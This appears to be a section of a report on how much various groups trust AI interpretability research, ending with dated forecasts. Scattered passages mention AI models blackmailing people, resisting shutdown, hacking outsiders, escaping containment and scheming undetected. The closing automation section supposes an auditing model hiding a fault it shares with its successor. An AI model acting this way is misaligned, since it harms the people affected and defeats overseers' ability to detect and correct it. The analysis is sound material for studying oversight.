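What different groups have written about interpretability claims, and how far they have relied on them, is a better measure of trust than funding, because investors can fund interpretability without believing most of what researchers say about it. If MacKenzie's certainty trough applies, the researchers who build the tools and outsiders should both have doubts, while the people who use or promote the tools should be confident.

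### Researchers who build the tools

Researchers who build interpretability tools are mostly cautious when they write for one another. For example, when Ayonrinde and Lindsey described their improved Jacobian lens in October 2026, Anthropic's team asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a 2026 paper by Orgad, Barez and ten colleagues from universities and companies, goes further and criticises the field as a whole. It reports that people often see interpretability as lacking practical impact, and argues that the field needs better standards for judging methods more than it needs new methods. The paper calls a finding actionable if the finding leads someone to do something useful outside interpretability research that they wouldn't otherwise have done. Suppose a sparse autoencoder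 (SAE) feature shows that a model learned a bad habit from mislabelled data, and the developers clean the data. The finding is actionable if nobody would have looked at the data without it, but not if ordinary tests had already exposed the problem.

Orgad and colleagues also distinguish between how precisely a paper describes an action and how well anyone has tested it. A remark that a result "could inform safety research" is both vague and untested. Their examples of specific, tested work include Anthropic's safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used the model's internal activity, but they say such successes are a relatively small part of the literature.

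They mainly blame incentives. Researchers can publish a new method without applying it to anything, and reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Many studies also use small models and look only at the next word. Outsiders who want to use the methods need to know a lot about a model's internals, and most methods require access to weights that the leading companies keep private.

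At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who called them insufficiently actionable. This figure, the most striking in Orgad and colleagues' paper, is weaker than it looks because a single objection was enough to count a paper. If each paper had three reviewers, and each independently objected to 8% of papers, about 22% of papers would have drawn an objection. An earlier citation study, which Orgad and colleagues also discuss, is more informative. It found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas and seldom because the papers had changed how anyone trained, designed or evaluated a model.

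So far this fits the near end of the trough, where the makers are uncertain, but Cammarata is an exception. He has studied neurons for years and was long pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, yet he states the working hypothesis of his October 2026 essay as fact in its title.

### Potts's replies to sceptics

Christopher Potts, who studies language and AI at Stanford University, defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) by answering the objections he heard most often. He wrote it for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, and said that everyone in the field was used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

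One objection is that a faithful explanation of a complex network must be too complex to use. Potts replied that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. This doesn't really answer the objection, because an explanation can be too long to use even if researchers can see every step of it.

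Potts had a better answer to the complaint that interpretability hasn't improved any models. In 2013, two researchers used a new method to trace what an image network responded to, which led them to a better network. The later discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better state-space models, a rival type of language model that had lacked such a mechanism. Orgad and colleagues also credit the discovery with influencing Mamba, a well-known state-space model.

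Some sceptics cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which holds that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat designs based on human insight. As a counterexample, Potts pointed to the way language models keep track of word order. Making the models bigger would not have been enough to overcome the limits of the original method. Researchers found those limits by studying the method, and replaced it with methods that can handle much longer texts.

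On safety, though, Potts largely agreed with the sceptics. He thought recent gains had come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem in its behaviour, found the cause through informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knew, none of this had required analysing the model's circuits. Potts wrote that he still had no "success story" to point to.

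He counted informal analysis as interpretability when defending the field's record on improving models, but not in the GPT-4o case. If informal analysis counts, interpretability helped to fix GPT-4o, and if it doesn't, fewer of the improvements on his list came from interpretability. Either way, the gap between the two records is smaller than he made it seem.

His concession is also now partly out of date. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published that autumn, is close to the kind of case he wanted, because changing the model's internal activity revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed.

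Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expected behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rose. But he advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety". Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams later responded to a similar problem in almost the opposite way, by keeping the connection to safety and looking for benefits they could deliver sooner.

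### Companies that rely on the tools

In November 2026, OpenAI included Goodfire and Transluce, both known for interpretability, among the outside groups it would embed to assess its models. This suggests that some people responsible for safety at OpenAI think the methods are worth having as a check. However, according to The Information, OpenAI had also been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, so the choice may partly reflect a wider commercial interest. Goodfire also has a reason to avoid upsetting a company that might buy it.

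Anthropic's staff clearly use the tools, but they don't appear to have the confidence that the trough predicts for users. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a definition of misalignment written with Anthropic's models in mind. Under this definition, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object. That understanding might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". A model could therefore scheme while producing a single word and leave no visible sign. People who define the problem this way can hardly think today's tools have solved it.

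Lindsey also proposes using interpretability to explain the causes of misalignment clearly to the public, which makes credibility more important. If a company says its model attacked a real system because the model believed it was in a simulation, outsiders can check that explanation only if they or an independent assessor have access to the model.

### The press

*MIT Technology Review* covered both hopeful and doubtful views in 2026. In July it reported that Anthropic had discovered a "hidden space" in its models, called the J-space, which influences their reasoning and could help people understand their behaviour. In October it covered the debate over Cammarata's essay. According to a summary of that article in *Media Monitor* (2026), one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another the most important AI paper of the year.

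The October article also reported criticism. Potts said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Hilton's 0.01% is compatible with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, because the two figures concern different things. Suppose 20 poles produce a behaviour and each has a 90% chance of having one main job. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 20 do is only about 12% (0.9²⁰). Understanding also has no agreed unit, so Hilton's figure is best read as "almost nothing" rather than as a measurement.

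The October coverage was more balanced than *Wired*'s 2024 headline about Anthropic looking inside the black box, but a few articles can't establish a trend. The timing probably helped the essay get attention. *MIT Technology Review* noted that it followed a summer in which AI agents escaped containment and caused disruption online, often without their developers' knowledge, leaving the industry eager for better oversight. The trough predicts that journalists will be doubtful because they are far from the research, but how doubtful an article sounds seems to depend heavily on which researchers the journalist calls.

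### Regulators and lawmakers

European law creates demand for explanations, but that is weak evidence that regulators trust mechanistic interpretability. Orgad and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires explainability for high-risk systems, and they cite its right to an explanation of individual decisions. The EU's data protection law also restricts automated decisions that significantly affect people, and requires safeguards such as the right to human intervention. A lender might be able to explain a loan refusal by listing the main factors, without knowing anything about the model's circuits.

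Regulators who worry about catastrophic risks would need credible evidence that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, which is much harder to provide. Orgad and colleagues consider this problem largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public. For policy purposes, they suggest judging interpretability by whether it makes audits and other oversight more feasible, and cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing deployment.

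According to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Calvin's criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Interpretability is supposed to help settle such questions about a model's goals, but Calvin's account doesn't show whether Anthropic relied on it for the letter.

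### Investors, and what Anthropic told each audience

In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion, which it expected to advance its "safety and interpretability research" and pay for more computing power. It didn't say how much would go to interpretability. The earlier rough estimate of $75 million a year for the whole field, based on 150 researchers, is about 0.1% of the money raised. Investors can therefore infer very little about how much Anthropic will spend on interpretability from its prominence in the announcement.

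Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says its status as a public benefit corporation is consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It also describes a trust, whose members have expertise in AI safety and other fields, that will generally be able to elect most of the board. These are reasons to trust how people will govern the company, which is different from trusting a tool to detect a dangerous model.

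The filing also warns investors that Anthropic's models could blackmail people, resist shutdown or create "existential risks" to society, according to a report in *The Register* quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless thought that Anthropic was playing down the danger and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary problem to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions can be accurate, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves legally. A warning therefore shows that a company considers something possible, but not how likely the company thinks it is.

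Anthropic's public research page, Anthropic's *Research*, gives the simplest version of the case for interpretability, describing it as "a foundation for AI safety". The company's statements to different audiences look like this side by side:

| Audience | What Anthropic told them | Doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|
| General readers (undated) | The team studies how models work "as a foundation for AI safety" | None |
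| Investors and the public, May 2026 | New funding should advance interpretability research | None |
| Interpretability researchers, October 2026 | An improved lens shows a model's intermediate reasoning more reliably | The results are preliminary |
| Buyers of its shares, October 2026 | Models could blackmail people or resist shutdown | About the models themselves |
| Congress, by October 2026 | The hacking incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals | None in the words Calvin quotes, but the company later walked them back |
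| Interpretability researchers, December 2026 | Safety work increasingly needs interpretability | Full understanding is no longer the main focus |

Most of these statements are compatible, since interpretability could be a foundation for safety in the long run even if current results are preliminary. But general readers see only what the research is for, while researchers also learn how far to trust it.

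The certainty trough partly explains this pattern, since Anthropic's promotional statements contain less doubt than its notes to researchers. It doesn't explain why investors read an upbeat announcement in May and a list of dangers in October, although their distance from the research hadn't changed. The first document was publicity and the second was a legal disclosure. Together with Cammarata's confidence and the caution in the definition of misalignment, this suggests that a document's purpose predicts its tone better than the reader's or writer's distance from the laboratory does.

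### Does candour cost trust or earn it?

A field may lose trust when its leading teams admit that they've given up their main goal. Critics can quote the admission, and readers may take it to cover more than it does. In May 2025, for example, the newsletter version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay presented Google DeepMind's retreat from SAEs as a retreat from mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

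There is little sign that candour caused the distrust of interpretability. Potts described widespread dismissal in August 2025, nearly four months before Nanda and colleagues announced Google DeepMind's change of direction. Orgad and colleagues blame the distrust among machine-learning researchers partly on missing evidence. People who build models want evidence that an interpretability method beats the alternatives with little extra effort, and for many lines of research nobody has provided it. This explanation is plausible, but Orgad and colleagues want the field to run more comparisons, and they didn't measure trust.

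The opposite view is that openly scaling back earns trust, because people can check the narrower claims that remain and can see that a team publishes its failures. To see why publishing failures matters, suppose researchers develop 100 methods, of which 30 work. A working method passes a test 90% of the time, and a useless one passes 20% of the time by luck. A team that tests each method once and reports every result will announce 27 real successes and 14 false ones, so about 66% of its announced successes are real. A team that tests each method up to five times and reports only the passes will announce about 30 real successes and 47 false ones, so only about 39% are real. Readers who know how each team works should trust the first team's successes much more, even though it is the only one that reports failures.

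There is little direct evidence that readers respond this way. Orgad and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's announcement approvingly and describe a community that is "actively pivoting". On the forum LessWrong, the announcement scored 151, and a prediction market gave it a 45% chance of ranking among the site's top fifty posts of 2025. This shows that the retreat interested people who already cared about AI safety, but not that it persuaded anyone who had dismissed the field. OpenAI's interest in Cammarata's work suggests that a bold claim can still attract a powerful audience. A better test would be to show machine-learning researchers the same successful result, with and without being told about the team's earlier failures, and ask whether they would use the method.

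Whether candour about dropping a promise helps credibility also depends on what replaces the promise. Google DeepMind's team proposed proxy tasks, on which outsiders can compare its methods with simpler ones. Anthropic has also been open about changing its goal, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether its research is likely to affect safety work, which is the new goal. In these documents, the clearest damage to Anthropic's credibility came from the confident explanation it gave Congress and then had to walk back.

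## Forecasts for 2027 to 2030 and how far to trust them

Few people have made forecasts about interpretability precise enough to score. On May 5, 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might do and gave a probability for each. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out about two weeks later, and Casper scored his forecasts against it the same day in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024).

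Casper gave a 99% chance that people would look at what activated the SAE's features and judge whether it made sense, 95% that they would edit the model using conveniently chosen features, and 80% that they would produce a proof of concept for some useful type of task. All three happened. None of his other seven predictions, which he gave chances of 5% to 25%, came true. One of those was that people would use the SAE to find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could.

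Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it didn't do, where p was the probability he had assigned. The total was −0.74, because the paper did 3 of the things and he had expected 3.74. This total rates the paper, not his forecasting. A common way to rate a forecaster is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Perfect forecasts score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Casper scored about 0.02, which is excellent, though he was forecasting only two weeks ahead.

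He concluded that the paper had underperformed, and began to worry that Anthropic's interpretability research was better explained by "safety washing" than by practical safety work. The score hardly supports this, because by his own probabilities the number of accomplishments would typically vary by about one in either direction, so three was an ordinary result. His better argument was that Anthropic had shown appealing examples without comparing SAEs with other methods on practical tasks.

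A follow-up question on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, was whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten within a year on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Traders on *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* gave this a 16% chance in April 2025, about a month before the deadline, and the question resolved "no". Fewer than 20 people had traded on it, so the price is weak evidence of what experts thought.

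### Yudkowsky's question about unfamiliar patterns

A much larger Manifold market, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful*, is about whether interpretability will reveal anything new about how language models think. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, opened it and will decide the result. To count, researchers must gain "transparency into any useful internal pattern within a Large Language Model" by the end of 2026, and the pattern must be one "whose semantics would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006".

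The second condition excludes a lot. Yudkowsky gives the example of a study that found where a model stored the location of the Eiffel Tower and edited it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. This wouldn't count, because programmers could already represent such a fact in 2006. Maps made of coordinates and standard statistical methods that a model had learned wouldn't count either. He wants to know what lets language models do things that older AI couldn't, such as talk like a person.

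The two-step path from "Dallas" to "Austin" would almost certainly fail this standard. Anthropic's 2026 finding that language models have something like a global workspace probably would too, because cognitive scientists proposed global workspaces in the 1980s.

The market stood at 26% in May 2026, with 789 traders. That price depends on both whether researchers will find such a pattern and whether Yudkowsky will accept it. If traders saw a 50% chance of a discovery that most researchers would call new, and a 50% chance that he would agree, the price would be 25%. He wrote the question to express his view that nobody would find one. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the companion site to a book he co-wrote, describes such research as "still in [its] infancy". He may judge the question fairly, but a forecast is easier to learn from if a public document can settle it.

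### Whether the hype cycle predicts anything

The "hype cycle" is one proposed pattern for what follows disappointment. The consultancy Gartner has published charts of it since 1995, according to *More than the Hype* (Armour, 2017). On these charts, expectations for a technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb to a plateau, where people use the technology routinely.

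Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, report that hype cycle charts strongly influence large companies' strategies and investments. They followed the curve through successive Gartner reports and examined the two theories behind it. One describes hype, and the other is the S-curve, in which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Combining them makes the chart hard to interpret, because a technology can keep improving while people lose interest in it. Interpretability would be hard to place on the curve, since Anthropic's team lowered its main goal in the same year that Goodfire's valuation passed $1 billion.

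Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for evidence of the cycle in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. They thought peaks and disappointments were worth studying, but not necessarily with Gartner's model. *The Economist* ran a rougher test in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), estimating that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

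So the curve is a poor forecasting tool, especially for dates. The last figure still suggests a starting estimate of about 40% for an eventual recovery, whereas Gartner's curve shows recovery as the normal course. Even 40% may be too high for research fields, since a list of breakthrough technologies leaves out many that failed early.

### From a reference class to a probability

A better method starts with similar cases and then considers how the present one differs:

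1. Choose a reference class, which is a set of past cases that resemble the one in question.
2. Find the base rate, the share of those cases in which the event happened. If there are only a few cases, add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that a tiny sample can't produce a forecast of 0% or 100%.
3. Adjust for named differences. It is easiest to do this with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and to multiply them by a factor for each difference.
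4. State a probability, a date and the observation that will settle the forecast.

One open question is whether Anthropic will say that it met its goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Gülen (2025) reported this goal in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, so journalists may well ask about it. Some people will read the deadline as the end of 2027, so a fair cutoff for an answer is June 30, 2028.

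One possible reference class is the goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). By December 2026 the company had closed five of them, calling four complete and retiring the fifth. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives 5 successes out of 7, or 71%, which is odds of 2.5 to 1.

Anthropic graded all five itself, and most of the completed goals were much easier than the 2027 one. Three of them were to write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data, publish policy proposals, and start unusual security projects. The company moved one of the deadlines for the security goal from May 15 to September 30. Only the search for holes in the company's safeguards was a hard research problem with a clear test.

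Three adjustments seem reasonable:

- The 2027 goal is harder than most of the others, so multiply the odds by 1/4.
- It isn't on the roadmap, so Anthropic has no regular occasion to report on it. Multiply by 1/3.
- Its wording is loose, and AI systems may speed up the research. Multiply by 1.5.

The new odds are 2.5 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1.5 ≈ 0.31, which is a probability of 24%.

Another reference class is dated goals for understanding or controlling what advanced models are trying to do. The clearest examples are OpenAI's four-year plan, whose team the company disbanded, and the interpretability part of the roadmap goal that Anthropic retired. Neither company announced success. Adding the imaginary success and failure to these two cases gives a base rate of 1 in 4, or odds of 1/3. These goals were already hard, so only the other two adjustments apply. The adjusted odds are 1/3 × 1/3 × 1.5 ≈ 0.17,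 or a probability of about 14%.

The base rates of 71% and 25% are far apart, but the adjusted forecasts are fairly close, partly by luck, because the multipliers are rough judgements. If the first adjustment were 1/2 instead of 1/4, the forecast from the roadmap class would be 38%. The second class resembles the 2027 goal more closely but contains only two cases. A forecast of 15% gives the second class most of the weight.

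### Eight forecasts

The forecasts below are original to this report. They are inferred from the record up to early December 2026, and most rest on less arithmetic than the worked example.

| By | Forecast | Probability | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2027 | Goodfire raises money or agrees to a sale at a valuation of at least $1.25 billion | 75% | An announcement, or a report by an established news organisation |
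| December 31, 2027 | Coefficient Giving opens a call for technical safety proposals that includes interpretability | 55% | The text of the call |
| March 31, 2028 | A new edition of the Shallow Review counts more people in pragmatic interpretability than in reverse engineering | 40% | The midpoints of its two estimates (void if it doesn't publish both) |
| June 30, 2028 | Anthropic says that it met its 2027 goal | 15% | A public statement by the company or Amodei that it met the goal, or that interpretability now reliably detects most model problems |
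| December 31, 2028 | Google DeepMind's or Anthropic's interpretability team makes full reverse engineering its main goal again | 20% | A post or paper by the team |
| December 31, 2028 | An AI company publishes a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for interpretability tools, from a blind test on at least 50 altered and 50 clean copies of a model it sells | 25% | A system card, risk report or paper |
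| December 31, 2028 | An AI company changes a model's risk rating and gives an interpretability finding as a main reason | 30% | A system card or risk report |
| December 31, 2030 | Researchers explain nearly everything that a language model as good as GPT-2 does | 35% | Replacing every part of the model with what the explanation predicts does no more damage than training it with 10% less compute, and a second group confirms this |

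The Goodfire forecast has the highest probability because OpenAI reportedly considered paying over $5 billion for the company. The main risks to the forecast are that AI companies generally fall in value or that Goodfire doesn't need money before 2028. Coefficient Giving is less certain to act. It is preparing for a future call, but it could instead fund people by invitation or put its money into new organisations.

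The Shallow Review forecast would require a large shift in headcount. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on that approach, against 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. The midpoints are 150 and 45, so 53 people would have to move from reverse engineering to pragmatic interpretability. Anthropic's change of direction may account for a good part of that, since Olah is listed under reverse engineering. Training programmes will probably add more. But the reviewers could easily keep people in their current categories, because many researchers do both kinds of work and the estimates are rough.

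A reasonable forecast is an 85% chance that Anthropic won't announce that it met the 2027 goal. That includes a 60% chance that it says nothing definite and a 25% chance that it says it missed, dropped or replaced the goal. On van Lente's account, silence would suggest that Amodei's promise never became a requirement. An open statement of failure would be a sign of candour, though it might come with a new goal that is just as hard to check.

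Full reverse engineering has only a 20% chance of becoming either team's main goal again by the end of 2028. More incidents would strengthen Lindsey's case for practical work, and teams seldom reverse a public change of direction within two or three years. The main reason the chance is not lower is that Cammarata reports that neurons are similarly readable in models with up to trillions of parameters. Nanda and colleagues also did not rule out ambitious work.

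A company could run the blind test with existing techniques, and AI agents have already made audits cheaper. The test would also meet the demand for objective measures that led Google DeepMind's team to change direction. But a poor result would embarrass the company, and a good one might encourage regulators to require the test. Companies have so far preferred to publish selected cases, similar to the demonstrations Casper correctly predicted in 2024.

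A change in a risk rating is slightly more likely, because one important finding is enough. But visible misbehaviour prompted Anthropic's change of rating in 2026 and will probably remain the usual reason for such changes. Interpretability may then explain an incident without being a main reason for the new rating.

If these probabilities are about right, roughly three of the eight forecasts will come true. The forecasts deserve only modest trust, because even if every probability is correct, the expected Brier score is about 0.20, not much better than the 0.25 from guessing 50% each time. Casper's forecasts scored much better because they covered events that were nearly certain or quite unlikely, and the deadline was two weeks away.

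### If AI systems do the research

The largest source of error in these forecasts is that AI systems may soon do most interpretability research themselves. Anthropic's earliest date for automating large research teams is early 2027, before any of the eight forecasts falls due. Tigges and colleagues already use AI agents to write descriptions of individual neurons. One test of a description is whether someone who has only the description can predict when the neuron will be active. Cammarata proposes running experiments on neurons and circuits "at agentic scale", with many agents testing explanations at once.

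This could make ambitious interpretability affordable. Suppose a model has a million neurons and a person needs 20 minutes to describe each one. Working 2,000 hours a year, that person would need about 167 years. If agents could describe neurons for 50 cents each, the job would cost $500,000, and a company could finish it in days by running many agents in parallel. Greenblatt's estimate of 200,000 pages for a very large model would also be less discouraging if people didn't have to write them.

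Researchers would still have to know whether the explanations written by agents were right. They would need to test each explanation as a whole, not just check neurons one at a time. For instance, they could use it to predict what the model will do in unusual situations or to find problems that someone has planted. If agents improve at writing explanations faster than people improve at testing them, the field could produce far more claims without becoming more reliable.

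The agents may also be untrustworthy. If a company uses a model to audit its successor, and both have learned to hide the same fault, a clean report is weak evidence that the successor lacks it. The company could instead use an older or weaker model that it has better reason to trust. tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, argues that weaker models can interpret larger ones because different models come to represent the world in similar ways. But the concepts that matter most in an audit may be ones that only the stronger model has.

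Automation affects the forecast for 2030 more than it affects any other forecast. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI agents will be doing most interpretability research by the end of 2028. Suppose also that researchers have a 50% chance of explaining a model as good as GPT-2 by the end of 2030 if that happens, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The total is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, which rounds to the 35% in the table. If the chance of automation were 90%, the total would be 46%, and if it were 20%, the total would be 18%.

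Even complete success on such a model might not help with the newest ones. If agents make interpretability ten times faster but also help companies build models ten times harder to understand, researchers will be no closer to understanding the models that worry them. A company might also use its agents to find a safer way to train models, which would make interpretability less necessary.

In any of these cases, the number of researchers would become a poor measure of how much work the field does. Five people directing thousands of agents could do more than today's whole field, so even if the Shallow Review forecast came true, we could learn almost nothing from it about the amount of work being done. Computing budgets would be a better measure, if companies published them.

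Automation could also make several forecasts wrong at once. If AI agents became very good at this research by 2028, the probabilities for a return to reverse engineering, a published blind test and a full explanation of a small model would probably all be too low. Those three errors would be evidence of one misjudgement about AI progress, not three failures of the reasoning about promises and funding.
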